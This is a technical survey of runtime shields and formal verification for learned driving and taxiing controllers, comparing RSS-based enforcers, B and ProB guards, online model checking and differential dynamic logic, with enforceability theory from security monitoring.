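Small errors in speed change the RSS distance a lot. If the enforcer in the example receives 29 instead of 30 metres per second for the ego car and 26 instead of 25 for the front car, it computes 79.5 metres, which is 13 metres too little. An engineer who knows the largest possible errors can add a margin to cover them. A margin does not help when a car is missing from the observation, because the enforcer then has no gap to compare with a threshold.

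*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to work out which perception errors a system can tolerate, without analysing its neural network. The example is an experimental system that steers an aeroplane along the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet, a neural network with 24 layers, uses a camera image to estimate how far the plane is from the line and how far its heading deviates. A controller then commands a left turn, a right turn or straight ahead. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

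The analysis models the controller and the plane's motion as a machine with finitely many states. It does not model the camera or the network, so the network's estimates can be arbitrarily wrong. An algorithm marks the states in which the plane breaks a safety limit, works backwards to the estimates that lead there, and removes those estimates. The remaining sequences of estimates form the weakest assumption, meaning the least that perception has to get right. The modelled plane is safe with a given network if and only if the network satisfies this assumption.

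Suppose the plane is well to the right of the line and points further right, so only a left turn is safe. The controller turns left if the network's estimate is correct, but also if the network reports that the plane is to the right and pointing straight, or near the line and pointing right. Those two errors are harmless, while any estimate that leads to another command is dangerous. Similarly, if the highway enforcer's only rule is to slow down when the gap is below the RSS distance, an error in the estimated gap matters only if it moves the estimate across that threshold.

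With three bands each for position and heading, the controller and plane together had 99 states, and the assumption had 7. With 101 bands for position, the counts were 92,709 and 301, and the computation took about 82 seconds. Assumptions this small can run as monitors beside the network.

A monitor cannot compare the network's estimates with the plane's true position, because the system relies on the network to find that position. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore computed a stricter assumption about the estimates alone. This works for the taxiing model because the estimates determine the commands, which determine where the plane goes. The guarantee then depends on the model of the plane's motion, which could be wrong in a gust of wind or on a slippery surface. For some systems, no assumption about the estimates alone is enough to ensure safety.

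They also estimated how often the monitor would report a violation, using the error rates of two versions of the network on 11,108 images. As the run gets longer, the probability that the network's estimates violate the assumption at some point approaches 1 for both versions, though more slowly for the more accurate one. A monitor of this kind will therefore interrupt almost any sufficiently long run, so the system needs a safe way to continue or stop after an interruption.

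### Other drivers

The RSS formula covers a front car that brakes as hard as physically possible, but not a car that moves into the gap. In the example, the ego car needs a gap of 27.5 metres to stop safely behind a car travelling at 25 metres per second. If such a car cuts in 20 metres ahead, the stopping condition fails at once, although the enforcer has made no mistake, and the induction does not cover this event. The ego car can brake and restore the distance if the new car keeps its speed, but the two collide if the new car brakes hard.

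A car behind can also hit the ego car. Prebet and colleagues treat this case separately from the car ahead. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates as hard as it can, and the ego car responds by accelerating too. Their proof covers only one other car, either ahead or behind, but an ego car between two others might need to brake for one and accelerate for the other. The Asmeta enforcer receives no information about cars behind, so at best it can prevent collisions that the ego car would cause by following too closely.

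When no worst case is available, researchers can still measure how much disturbance a controller withstands. In *On The Road Again (Safely)*, Betancourt and Castiglioni (2025) modelled a highway on which one car follows an agent's decisions and the others belong to an unpredictable environment. They used statistical model checking, which estimates from a sample of simulated runs whether a property holds, to analyse how robust the agent's behaviour is to perturbations. The estimate has a margin of error and depends on which perturbations the researchers modelled.

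### The model and the simulator

Even when all four premises hold in the formal model, the simulator may compute a different motion. Highway-env calculates movement in small time steps using Euler's method, which treats speed as constant within each step. If it uses the speed at the start of the step, a braking car travels slightly too far in each step. From 30 metres per second, the car would stop 1.5 metres too far with 10 steps per second, and 15 centimetres too far with 100. Bombarda and colleagues used the simulator's default of 15 steps per second, which would give an error of 1 metre.

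Errors of this kind explain why Prebet and colleagues saw crashes when the ego car made emergency stops that their proof had shown to be safe. There were 181 crashes with ordinary traffic and 40 with braking traffic. Real cars do not move in steps, so the proof was closer to reality than the simulation in these cases. An enforcer in a simulator that moves cars in steps needs an extra margin that the formula does not include.

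The simulator also produced speeds slightly below zero or above the maximum. One of the researchers' two enforcers intervenes only if the present state satisfies the conditions of the proof. They widened the permitted speed range because these impossible speeds would otherwise have disabled this enforcer. In its usual form, the method also checks whether the formal model allows each change in the traffic. In early experiments, the simulator deviated from the model so much that this check would have disabled the enforcer in most situations, so the researchers kept only the check that the ego car can still stop.

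With a strict check, the enforcer runs only where the proof's premises hold, so the guarantee applies whenever the enforcer is active, but the car has no enforcer where the model is slightly wrong. A relaxed check keeps the enforcer active there, but the evidence that it works in those cases comes from experiments rather than from the proof.

Prebet and colleagues call the mismatch the model-to-simulation gap. They treat their model as correct and the simulator as faulty because the case study's written specification supports the model. They acknowledge that this is not always justified and that a project may have no such document. In such cases, an engineer has to find out whether the model or the simulator better describes the real car, which a proof about the model cannot establish.

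### When the car changes

A premise that is true when the proof is written can become false later. Brakes wear out, tyres lose grip and passengers add weight. In the earlier example, weaker brakes raised the RSS distance from 92.5 to 123 metres. An enforcement model with the old constant would let the agent accelerate at 100 metres, where it should already be braking.

Checking the Asmeta model again would not reveal an outdated braking rate, because the three invariants hold whatever RSS distance the model computes. Bombarda and colleagues list updating the model as the last step of their process, but they did not do this for the highway.

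Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, measured the effect of an outdated enforcer, or shield. They simulated a simple vehicle that must reach a goal among ten circular obstacles. A neural network chooses the vehicle's acceleration and turning rate. The shield changes the network's choice as little as possible while keeping the distance to each obstacle larger than the braking distance m·v²/(2·F_b), where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F_b its maximum braking force. Doubling the mass or halving the braking force doubles the braking distance.

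The network was trained with a vehicle mass of 1 and a braking force of 2. Five trained networks were then tested for 100 runs at each setting, with masses from 0.4 to 1.6 and braking forces from 0.5 to 3.5. When the shield kept its original values, collisions occurred mainly with weak brakes or a heavy vehicle, where the real braking distance was longer than the shield allowed for. After the shield's values were updated, there were no collisions at any setting. With weak brakes, the corrected shield intervened more often because it had to keep the vehicle further from obstacles. With strong brakes, the vehicle reached its goal more often.

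Updating the network mattered less than updating the shield. Stolz and colleagues trained the network further or retrained it from scratch, with the updated shield in place. This helped when the vehicle could accelerate harder than before but otherwise made little difference. They attribute the small effect partly to the vehicle's simplicity and expect larger effects in more complex systems.

They propose storing the shield with the system's other engineering models and linking their parameters. Each model permits certain values for the mass, the forces and the equations of motion, and the shield is consistent only if every model permits the values it uses. When an engineer changes the brakes in one model, a rule updates the shield automatically. For the network, whose weights cannot be interpreted in this way, they instead set minimum scores for its behaviour, such as how often it reaches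 the goal.

The method depends on someone recording the change. In the experiment, the simulated environment supplied the new mass and forces exactly, and the motion had no random disturbances. A car in use would have to estimate how well its brakes work, and if the estimate were too high, the updated shield would leave too little distance for braking, just as the outdated one did.

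## How do other formal models perform on the same driving task?

Other research groups have paired different formal models with agents on the same simulated highway. The models differ mainly in how they account for the cars' motion, which the Asmeta rules leave out. With the B method, an engineer works out safe distances in advance and writes them into the conditions for each action. Online model checking calculates the possible outcomes of a proposed action at every decision. With differential dynamic logic, an engineer describes the motion in differential equations and proves once, before any drive, which actions keep the car safe.

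### Blocking actions with a B model

The B method is a formal method for specifying and verifying software, with a notation based on set theory and logic. A B model consists of variables, an invariant and operations. Each operation has a guard and a list of changes to the variables. An abstract state machine fires every rule whose guard holds, whereas ProB executes one enabled operation at a time, so two B operations cannot write conflicting outputs in the same step. However, a badly written B model can block every operation and leave the agent without an action.

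Vu, Dunkelau and Leuschel published a B model of the highway in 2024, and their results helped to inspire the ABZ case study. The model has one operation for each of the agent's five actions, and the guards act as the shield. Each decision takes five steps:

1. The agent observes the traffic and passes the observation to ProB, together with its last action.
2. ProB sets the model's variables to the observed values and checks that the last action had the effect the model expects.
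3. ProB evaluates the guards in this state and returns the list of enabled operations.
4. The agent picks the enabled operation for which its network estimates the highest reward.
5. The simulator executes the action, and the traffic changes.

The check in step 2 tests whether the car carried out the command as the model describes, which the Asmeta enforcer assumes. After FASTER, for example, the model allows the ego car's speed to have dropped by at most 0.05 metres per second, unless the car has crashed. If a command works differently in the simulator than in the model, ProB can detect the difference during an ordinary run.

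The guards in the 2024 model use fixed distances:

| Operation | ProB blocks it when |
|---|---|
| FASTER | The car ahead is less than 40 metres away |
| IDLE | The car ahead is less than 30 metres away |
| LANE_LEFT, LANE_RIGHT | On that side there is a car within 10 metres ahead or behind, a slower car 10 to 30 metres ahead, or a faster car 10 to 20 metres behind |
| SLOWER | The car ahead is less than 10 metres away and a lane change is possible |

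The lane guards cover cars approaching from behind, which the Asmeta lane rule does not. The guard for SLOWER forces the agent to swerve when braking would probably come too late, and it always leaves at least one operation enabled. The distances do not vary with speed, so a car travelling at 30 metres per second is allowed to accelerate 41 metres behind a car travelling at 25, although the RSS distance in the earlier example was 92.5 metres. The computed shield in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a 20-metre distance and has the same weakness.

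### What the B shields achieved

Vu, Dunkelau and Leuschel trained two agents to drive on three lanes, making one decision per second. The base agent lost 1 point of reward for a collision. The other lost 2 points and gained more for driving in the right lane. Each agent drove 1,000 times with the shield and 1,000 times without it, and each drive lasted 60 seconds or until the agent crashed.

The shield doubled the base agent's share of runs without a crash, from 45.4 to 91.8 per cent. It also lowered the agent's average speed from 23.4 to 21.5 metres per second, but the average distance per run rose from 876 to 1,213 metres because fewer runs ended early. The average reward, which the agent had learned to maximise, rose from 30.4 to 42.9. The shielded car still often drove too close to others. It stayed at least 10 metres from cars ahead and behind and 2 metres from cars to the side throughout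 only 49.2 per cent of its runs.

For the agent with the higher penalty, almost all the remaining crashes happened when the car ahead was driving more slowly than the ego car's lowest target speed of 20 metres per second. The ego car was already at that speed, so SLOWER had no effect. Lowering the minimum slightly, for example to 19, did not solve the problem, because the ego car then sometimes fell behind all the other traffic and drove alone without risk of collision.

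For later tests, Vu retrained both agents with target speeds from 0 to 40 metres per second and a larger reward for speed. Leuschel wrote a new shield that calculates the distances with the RSS formula. It blocks FASTER or IDLE if that action would not preserve the RSS distance, and it blocks a lane change if a car in the next lane would be too close. If the car ahead is too close and the gap is shrinking while a car ahead in a neighbouring lane is pulling away, the shield permits the lane change and blocks SLOWER. Sometimes no action can restore the RSS distance, for example when cars surround the ego car.

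Vu also trained an adversarial agent, rewarding it for high speed, lane changes and collisions. The table shows the percentage of runs without a crash, out of 1,000 runs for each combination.

| Experiment | Agent | No shield | Fixed distances | RSS distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Base | 45.4 | 91.8 | – |
| 2024 | Higher penalty | 78.5 | 97.4 | – |
| Later | Base | 93.0 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Later | Higher penalty | 98.0 | 99.9 | 100 |
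| Later | Adversarial | 0.5 | 23.9 | 98.7 |

The new training settings alone helped the base agent about as much as the first shield had. For both ordinary agents, the two shields differ by a single crash in 1,000 runs, too little to show which is better. With the adversarial agent, the shield with fixed distances, which looked nearly perfect with the ordinary agents, prevented fewer than a quarter of crashes, while the shield with RSS distances prevented almost all of them.

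The adversarial agent still crashed in 13 runs under the RSS shield. Vu explains that the car was travelling at top speed in most of them, and he attributes the crashes to its braking distance being shorter than the distance it could see. The explanation makes sense only if the braking distance was longer, so that the car could not stop for something that had just come into view.

### Replaying a crash

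ProB can also replay a recorded drive as a sequence of operations on the model. In one recording without a shield, the agent moved to the centre lane at high speed, braked too late and hit the car ahead. When Vu, Dunkelau and Leuschel replayed the recording with the guards switched on, the replay stopped at LANE_LEFT, because its guard was false. The shield would have prevented this crash by intervening several seconds earlier, although a replay cannot show what the agent would have done instead.

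Vu and Leuschel developed the RSS shield iteratively. Vu ran many simulations to estimate the crash rate and replayed the crashes to find their causes. Leuschel changed the guards, and Vu replayed the same crashes to confirm that the new guards prevented them. He then reran the simulations, since a change that prevents one crash can cause others. This process can only correct faults that appear in the simulations, so it depends on runs with dangerous situations, such as those the adversarial agent creates.

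Neither B shield comes with a proof that the car will not collide. ProB can exhaustively check models with finitely many states, but Vu used it to test the agents and shields. He describes the RSS shield as preliminary.

### Searching ahead at every decision

The guards of a B model depend on an engineer's judgement about which distances are safe. In *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues instead have a model checker work out the consequences of an action, as far as the next decision. Their formal model contains the state of all the vehicles and the rules by which they speed up, slow down and move. At each decision, the shield does the following:

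1. It takes a list of all the agent's actions, ranked from best to worst.
2. It sets the formal model to the positions and speeds in the current observation.
3. For the action at the top of the list, the model checker searches for a counterexample, meaning a sequence of events that breaks the safety rule.
4. If the search finds none, the car executes the action. If it finds one, the shield tests the next action on the list.

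With five actions, each decision needs at most five short searches. The car executes the action the agent ranks highest among those that pass, so the shield overrides the agent no more than the safety rule requires.

The safety rule is that the time to collision with any other vehicle must never fall below 2 seconds. The time to collision is how long the two cars would take to touch if both kept their present speeds:

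```
time to collision = gap / (v_r − v_f)
```

As before, v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. If the rear car is not faster, the cars are not approaching each other, so the rule holds. Tran and colleagues chose 2 seconds because a Japanese safety standard and United Nations guidelines on collision warnings treat it as the point where emergency action becomes necessary.

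The rule permits much smaller gaps than RSS. With the ego car at 30 metres per second and the front car at 25, a gap of 10 metres gives a time to collision of 2 seconds. At these speeds and the braking rates used before, the stopping gap is 27.5 metres.

A search that ends at the next decision can therefore approve an action when a collision is already unavoidable. Suppose the gap is 15 metres and the front car starts braking as hard as it can. If the ego car also brakes, after one second the gap is 10 metres, with the ego car moving at 25 metres per second and the front car at 20. The time to collision is exactly 2 seconds, so SLOWER passes the search. At the next decision, no action passes, because even hard braking would reduce the time to collision to 1 second. The cars collide two seconds after that decision.

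A longer search would have found the problem earlier, but every extra decision multiplies the number of possible events. A better remedy is to change the rule so that the search checks whether the ego car can still stop behind the front car. Looking one decision ahead would then be enough. By the induction described earlier, braking would always pass this check, so the shield could always find a safe action.

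The search result also depends on what the model allows other cars to do. Suppose the ego car drives 5 metres behind another car and both travel at 30 metres per second. If the model assumes that the front car will keep its speed, IDLE passes because the cars are not getting closer. If the model allows the front car to brake, the search finds a counterexample.

Tran and colleagues tested the shield with several agents on a single lane and on three lanes. They report on their project page that it effectively prevents collisions and reduced driving efficiency only slightly. The page gives no crash rates or distances, so this result cannot be compared with the percentages for the B shields.

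### Proving safety for a drive of any length

Differential dynamic logic extends ordinary logic with programs that combine decisions and continuous motion, called hybrid programs. Prebet and colleagues used it to prove that the car in the written specification never collides, however long it drives. Hybrid programs have seven kinds of statement:

| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x := θ | Set x to the value θ |
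| x := * | Set x to any value at all |
| ?ψ | Continue only if the condition ψ holds |
| x′ = θ & ψ | Let x change continuously at the rate θ, as long as ψ holds |
| α ∪ β | Run either α or β |
| α ; β | Run α, then β |
| α* | Run α any number of times, including none |

Prebet and colleagues explain the method with a toy car on a straight line. The car is at position p and must stay at a positive position, as if there were a wall at zero. Its controller chooses the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. The model and the safety claim are:

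```
controller:  v := * ; ?(p + T·v > 0)
motion:      t := 0 ; p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T
claim:       T > 0 and p > 0  →  [(controller ; motion)*] p > 0
```

The controller may choose any velocity v that satisfies p + Tv > 0, so the car's position would still be positive after T seconds. The car then moves for at most T seconds, measured by the clock t. The square brackets mean that the condition after them holds after every possible run of the program inside them.

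Suppose T is half a second and the car is at 10 metres. A velocity of −15 metres per second passes the condition because 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, but −25 fails because 10 − 12.5 = −2.5. If the car travels at −15 for the full half second, it reaches 2.5 metres. From there the controller may choose only velocities above −5, so the car can keep approaching the wall but never reach it.

The proof is by induction on the number of times the loop runs. The car's position starts positive, and any permitted velocity keeps it positive until the next decision. The proof covers every controller that obeys the condition, including networks not yet trained. A model that permits a range of safe behaviour is called a control envelope, and engineers try to make it as wide as the proof allows.

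### The highway proof

The highway model has the same form, with two cars on a single lane. Each pass through the loop has four parts:

1. The other car chooses any acceleration between its hardest braking and its maximum.
2. The ego car's controller also chooses any acceleration. If it fails a safety condition, the ego car must instead brake if it is behind the other car, or accelerate if it is ahead. The program may skip this part if the controller last ran less than T seconds ago.
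3. A car that has stopped, or that has reached its top speed, stops braking or accelerating.
4. Both cars move, with speed as the rate of change of position and acceleration as the rate of change of speed.

Skipping the second part is what lets the time between decisions vary, as in the timing premise described earlier.

Prebet and colleagues proved that an ego car driving behind another car never touches it if, at the start, the ego car could stop behind it. This condition cannot be weakened, because without it the other car could brake so hard that no controller would prevent a crash.

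When the ego car is ahead, the proof uses the same reasoning from the viewpoint of an observer moving at top speed. To this observer, both cars seem to roll backwards, and a car that accelerates to top speed seems to brake to a stop. The condition is then that the cars would still be apart if both accelerated to top speed.

The theorem prover KeYmaera X, which checks every step of such a proof, took about 15 seconds for each of these two results. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer still had to find the conditions and guide the prover through the proof.

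### From the proof to a run-time check

A proof about a hybrid program doesn't show that a neural network obeys the program's conditions. Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex technique closes this gap by turning the proved controller into a formula. A monitor uses the formula to check whether the proved controller could have produced the observed output from the observed input.

For the toy car, ModelPlex compares the values before a decision with the values after it, written p⁺, v⁺ and t⁺. The controller can set the velocity to any value that passes its test, so v⁺ must satisfy p + Tv⁺ > 0. It has no statement that changes the position, so p⁺ must equal p. The clock must start again at zero. Together, these give:

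```
p⁺ = p  and  p + T·v⁺ > 0  and  t⁺ = 0
```

The formula contains no programs or differential equations, so checking it takes only a few arithmetic operations. If it holds, the real controller did something that the proved controller could also have done, so the proof applies to that decision. The check doesn't use the controller's code or weights.

The highway result gives a separate condition for each action. Prebet and colleagues assume that the ego car is behind and could still stop safely when it decides. Under that assumption, braking is always allowed. The other actions require a minimum gap, shown here for the earlier example, in which the ego car travels at 30 metres per second, the front car travels at 25, and all acceleration and braking rates are 5 metres per second squared.

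| Action | Minimum gap | Decision every 1 s | Decision every 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | None beyond the starting assumption | 27.5 m | 27.5 m |
| Idle | Stopping gap plus the distance driven before the next decision | 57.5 m | 42.5 m |
| Accelerate | RSS distance | 92.5 m | 58.75 m |

The proof's condition for accelerating is the RSS formula in a different algebraic form, so the proof supports the threshold that Bombarda and colleagues use, under the premises discussed earlier. It also shows that their rule is stricter than necessary for other actions. At a gap of 70 metres with one decision per second, the Asmeta model replaces IDLE with SLOWER, although keeping the current speed for another second is safe.

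### Three ways to use the condition

Prebet and colleagues tried three uses of the ModelPlex condition: overriding a controller, restricting its choices and verifying it in advance.

VeriPhy builds monitored controllers, which override a proposed action if it fails the condition. In the toy example, a proposed velocity of −25 would fail, and a fallback controller could stop the car instead. VeriPhy normally also generates machine code with a proof that the code computes the condition correctly, accounting for rounding. The highway tests used a Python version without this guarantee.

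Justified Speculative Control, which Fulton and Platzer introduced in 2018, chooses the safe action to which the network assigns the highest probability. Suppose the toy car's network assigns 60 per cent to −25, 30 per cent to −15 and 10 per cent to standing still. The shield discards −25 because it fails the condition, and the car travels at −15. The method can also run during training, so the agent never takes a provably unsafe action while it learns. Vu trained without a shield because he wanted his agents to experience the consequences of bad decisions.

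Prebet and colleagues tested both methods on their first network, which brakes and accelerates directly. The table gives the average reward and the percentage of crashes in 1,000 runs, both for ordinary traffic and for traffic in which the front car makes an emergency stop. The figures for ordinary traffic come from their 2025 conference slides.

| Traffic | Network alone | Fallback override | Likeliest safe action |
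|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.63, 0% | 16.72, 0% | 17.63, 0% |
| Emergency stop | 5.44, 99.6% | 16.47, 0% | 16.47, 0% |

In ordinary traffic, where the network alone had no crashes, the override lowered the reward by about 5 per cent. With the shield that picks the most likely safe action, the average reward and its spread were identical to those of the network alone, so the shield probably changed very little there. In the emergency stops, each method tripled the network's score.

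The results agree with the proof, although the shield ran with the relaxed check described earlier. With no crashes in 1,000 runs, the true crash rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent per run, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

### Verifying the network with the same condition

Before a network can drive without a monitor, a verifier must show that its output satisfies the condition for every input the car could encounter. VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, uses the proof to state precisely what the verifier must check. For the toy car, where the network g takes the position and returns the velocity, the statement is:

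```
for every p:  p > 0  →  p + T·g(p) > 0
```

The condition on the left comes from the proof's induction and limits the check to states that a safe car can reach. If T is half a second, a network that always returns −p passes, because p − 0.5p is positive whenever p is. A network that always returns −15 fails at every position up to 7.5 metres.

The highway condition contains squares and products of speeds, which most tools for verifying networks cannot handle. NCubeV can handle them, and it lists all the input regions in which a network fails. Prebet and colleagues used it to check the first network, which has two layers of 256 neurons, in situations with two cars. NCubeV took 3.6 hours and found 14,917 regions in which the network fails.

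Prebet and colleagues then ran the simulator from one example input in each region. These runs produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, and braking would have prevented every one. When the front car made an emergency stop, 3,593 runs ended in a crash. Yet the same network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs in ordinary traffic. They suspect that the simulator starts its runs from only a small part of the possible situations, so ordinary testing rarely reaches the dangerous ones.

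The second network had more crashes in ordinary traffic (4,852), but it does not necessarily drive worse than the first. Its check covered up to five cars instead of two, and the number and size of the regions depend on how each network divides up its inputs.

With an enforcer, which adds a few lines of arithmetic at run time, the first network did better in the emergency stops than the network retrained for emergencies. It scored 16.47 with either enforcement method, while the retrained network scored 16.08 on its own. The retrained network had a slight advantage in this comparison because its car always had its full braking power of 5 metres per second squared.

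### Comparing the results

The methods cannot be ranked from these measurements because the groups used different agents, simulator settings and metrics. Vu trained his own agents for three lanes and ran them for up to 60 seconds. Bombarda and colleagues ran the agents supplied with the case study for 100 seconds, on one lane and on three. Prebet and colleagues trained networks with a different set of controls for a single lane. Rewards from different groups have no common scale, so a score of 45.7 in Vu's tests does not mean better driving than 17.6 in theirs.

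The difference in traffic matters even more. Prebet and colleagues tested their enforcers against a front car that makes an emergency stop. Such stops were rare or absent in the ordinary traffic used in the tests by Vu and by Bombarda and colleagues.

The B shield and the Asmeta enforcer can be roughly compared because both use the RSS formula and were tested on three lanes, at one decision per second, with an agent that had learned to crash. Vu's agent crashed 13 times in about 17 hours of simulated driving, or roughly 0.8 times an hour. The agent of Bombarda and colleagues crashed once in 1.4 hours, or 0.7 times an hour. A single crash is too few for a reliable rate, but there is no reason here to think that one formal language made the car safer than the other. Both groups traced crashes to what the car could see.

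The table below omits the last approach in the ABZ group, the Stark model of Betancourt and Castiglioni, because it analyses an agent's behaviour but does not correct it. They also discuss using Stark to validate learned agents on the highway in the same way.

| Method | What the model describes | When it intervenes | How it picks the replacement | What its developers proved | Measured results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
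| Abstract state machine in Asmeta | Distance and lane rules, without motion | The gap or the right lane triggers a rule, whatever the agent proposes | Each rule has a fixed action | The output follows the distance rules on a single lane | 1 crash in 800 runs |
| B model in ProB, with RSS distances | The agent's actions, their guards and expected effects | Before the agent chooses | The agent takes its best action among those enabled | Nothing about collisions | No crashes in 1,000 runs for each of two ordinary agents, 13 in 1,000 for the adversarial agent |
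| Online model checking | Vehicle positions, speeds and motion up to the next decision | An action could reduce the time to collision below 2 seconds | The next action in the agent's ranking that passes | Each search covers the model up to the next decision | Collisions prevented at a small cost in efficiency, without published rates on the project page |
| Differential dynamic logic with a fallback | Continuous motion of two cars on one lane | The proposed action fails the proved condition | Brakes | No collision in the model, for any length of drive | No crashes in 1,000 runs for each kind of traffic, with a 5% lower reward in ordinary traffic |
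| Differential dynamic logic with Justified Speculative Control | The same | The same, if the car could still stop safely | The likeliest action that passes | The same | No crashes in 1,000 runs for each kind of traffic, with no loss of reward in ordinary traffic |
| Differential dynamic logic with network verification | The same, plus the network | Never, because the check takes place before driving | None | Neither network met the condition | 538 and 4,852 crashes reproduced in ordinary traffic |

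## Which rules can be enforced at all, and how do temporal-logic monitors compare?

The highway enforcers all uphold safety properties, which, unlike rules such as "eventually arrive", are broken at an identifiable moment. Researchers in program verification and computer security found that the kinds of rule an enforcer can uphold depend on whether it can only stop the system or can also hold back or change its actions.

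### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such runs. They define two kinds of property:

```
P is a safety property if, for every run σ not in P,
   some finite prefix of σ has no continuation that lies in P

P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states
   has some continuation that lies in P
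```

The first definition formalizes the one used so far. "Eventually reach the exit" is a liveness property because any drive in progress could still reach the exit.

Many practical rules, such as "reach the exit without a collision", combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property S and a liveness property L. S is the smallest safety property that contains P, which for the exit rule is the set of all runs without a collision. L consists of every run in P and every run outside S, so a run in both S and L must be in P. L is a liveness property because any finite sequence either has a continuation in P or has only continuations outside S, and both kinds of continuation are in L.

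In these definitions, a continuation can be any sequence of states, even a physically impossible one. A car travelling at 40 metres per second, 1 metre behind a stationary lorry, therefore has a collision-free continuation in which it stops instantly. An enforcer needs a continuation that the car can physically follow.

### Enforcers that can only halt

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analysed enforcers that watch a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a security policy. Firewalls and many operating-system checks work this way. Because such an enforcer observes only the steps so far, it can enforce a policy only if whether a run complies depends on that run alone, every violation occurs within finitely many steps, and later steps cannot repair a violation. Schneider showed that a policy that meets these conditions is a safety property. A ban on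 leaking secrets fails the first condition, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have output in other runs.

Schneider described these enforcers as security automata. One example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in the state "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. That state has no transition for sending, so the enforcer terminates the program if it tries to send a message.

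Several halting enforcers that monitor the same program together enforce all their policies, because each can only stop the program. Enforcers that correct actions do not combine this easily, which is why the highway rules needed mutually exclusive guards.

Terminating a program cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Termination does not stop the clock, so the wait exceeds the limit anyway. If the limit counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, termination works. Driving rules resemble the version in seconds, since a car keeps moving after its software stops.

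An enforcer can prevent some events but only observe others, such as the passage of time or the braking of the car ahead. This distinction also explains the time limits in the care robot's rules. No enforcer can guarantee that a sleeping patient wakes within five minutes. The robot's rule is enforceable because it specifies a substitute, alerting a nurse, that the robot can carry out itself.

### Enforcers that hold actions back

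Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), asked what an enforcer gains if it can do more than halt. They judge enforcers by two standards:

- An enforcer is sound if everything it lets out obeys the rule.
- An enforcer is transparent if it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the rule.

Ligatti and colleagues require an enforcer to be sound, meaning it prevents violations, and transparent, meaning it preserves compliant runs. Soundness alone is not enough, because an enforcer could satisfy most rules by blocking everything. The group proved that, under a stricter reading of transparency in which compliant runs must come out exactly unchanged, halting enforcers can uphold the safety properties that a computer can check and that permit the program to do nothing.

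Their stronger enforcer, the edit automaton, can suppress or insert actions, so it can hold actions back until the rule allows them. Suppose the rule is that any program that acts must eventually record an audit. The edit automaton suppresses each action and lets the program continue as though the action had succeeded. When the program performs the audit, the automaton inserts all the suppressed actions in their original order, followed by the audit. If the audit never comes, no action takes effect, which also obeys the rule. A halting enforcer would have to stop the program at its first action, even if an audit was about to follow.

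This technique works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. The enforcer releases the actions it has held each time the run so far satisfies the property. On a valid run this happens infinitely often, so the enforcer eventually releases every action. On an invalid run it happens only finitely many times, and the output ends at the last valid prefix. Renewal properties include every safety property and some liveness properties.

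The rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens is not in this class. Suppose a program always opens a new file before closing the previous one. It eventually closes every file, so the run is valid, but at least one file is open at every moment after the start. The enforcer never reaches a point where it can release the actions, so it holds them forever.

*What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2011) sorts properties more finely, by how many prefixes of a valid infinite run are themselves valid. The examples in the table are simplified.

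| Class | Valid prefixes of a valid infinite run | Example | Enforceable by holding actions back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | All of them | Never grant a resource before someone requests it | Yes |
| Guarantee | At least one | Grant a resource at some point | Yes |
| Response | Infinitely many | Eventually acknowledge every request | Yes |
| Persistence | All but finitely many | From some point on, always stay in the right lane | Not in general |

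Their test for enforceability requires every invalid infinite run to have a longest valid prefix, where the enforcer can stop releasing actions. The lane example fails because a car that changes lanes forever breaks the rule but returns to the right lane infinitely often. The drive up to each return is valid, so there is no longest valid prefix. The test depends only on the property, so it applies to any enforcer with a finite but unlimited memory. An earlier paper by Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, *Enforcement Monitoring wrt. the Safety-Progress Classification of Properties*, described how to generate an enforcer automatically from an automaton for a safety, guarantee or response property.

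### Why a car cannot wait

Holding actions back works only while nobody outside the system needs to see them. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide that the program should never have sent it. They add that delaying some actions changes their effect. A lane change is one example, because the space beside the car may be gone two seconds later.

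*Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022), a survey of enforcers for learned agents, describes the same constraint. An enforcer cannot pause the environment while it computes, so it must immediately execute or replace the agent's action. This rules out the technique that made response properties enforceable. An engineer who wants a car to eventually do something can either add a deadline, which turns the rule into a safety property, or leave it to the agent.

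Könighofer and colleagues also warn that classical enforcers intervene only when the next event would break the rule, which may be too late for a physical system. This is why the highway enforcer already counts following too closely as unsafe.

### Correcting inputs and outputs within one tick

Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016), in *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*, designed enforcers for systems that can neither halt nor wait. Such a system runs in cycles called ticks. In each tick it reads its inputs, computes its outputs and emits them. The enforcer sits on both sides of the program, and each tick has four steps:

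1. The enforcer reads the inputs and changes them if no output could make them acceptable.
2. The program computes its outputs from the possibly changed inputs.
3. The enforcer checks the inputs and outputs together and changes the outputs if necessary.
4. The enforcer releases the result and updates its own state.

Their example has two input signals, A and B, and one output signal, R. The rule forbids B from occurring in the same tick as A or R. Suppose A and B arrive together. The enforcer must drop at least one, and it drops A. The program reacts to B by emitting R, which the enforcer removes because B is present. Two separate enforcers, one for inputs and one for outputs, could not enforce this rule, because the check on R depends on B.

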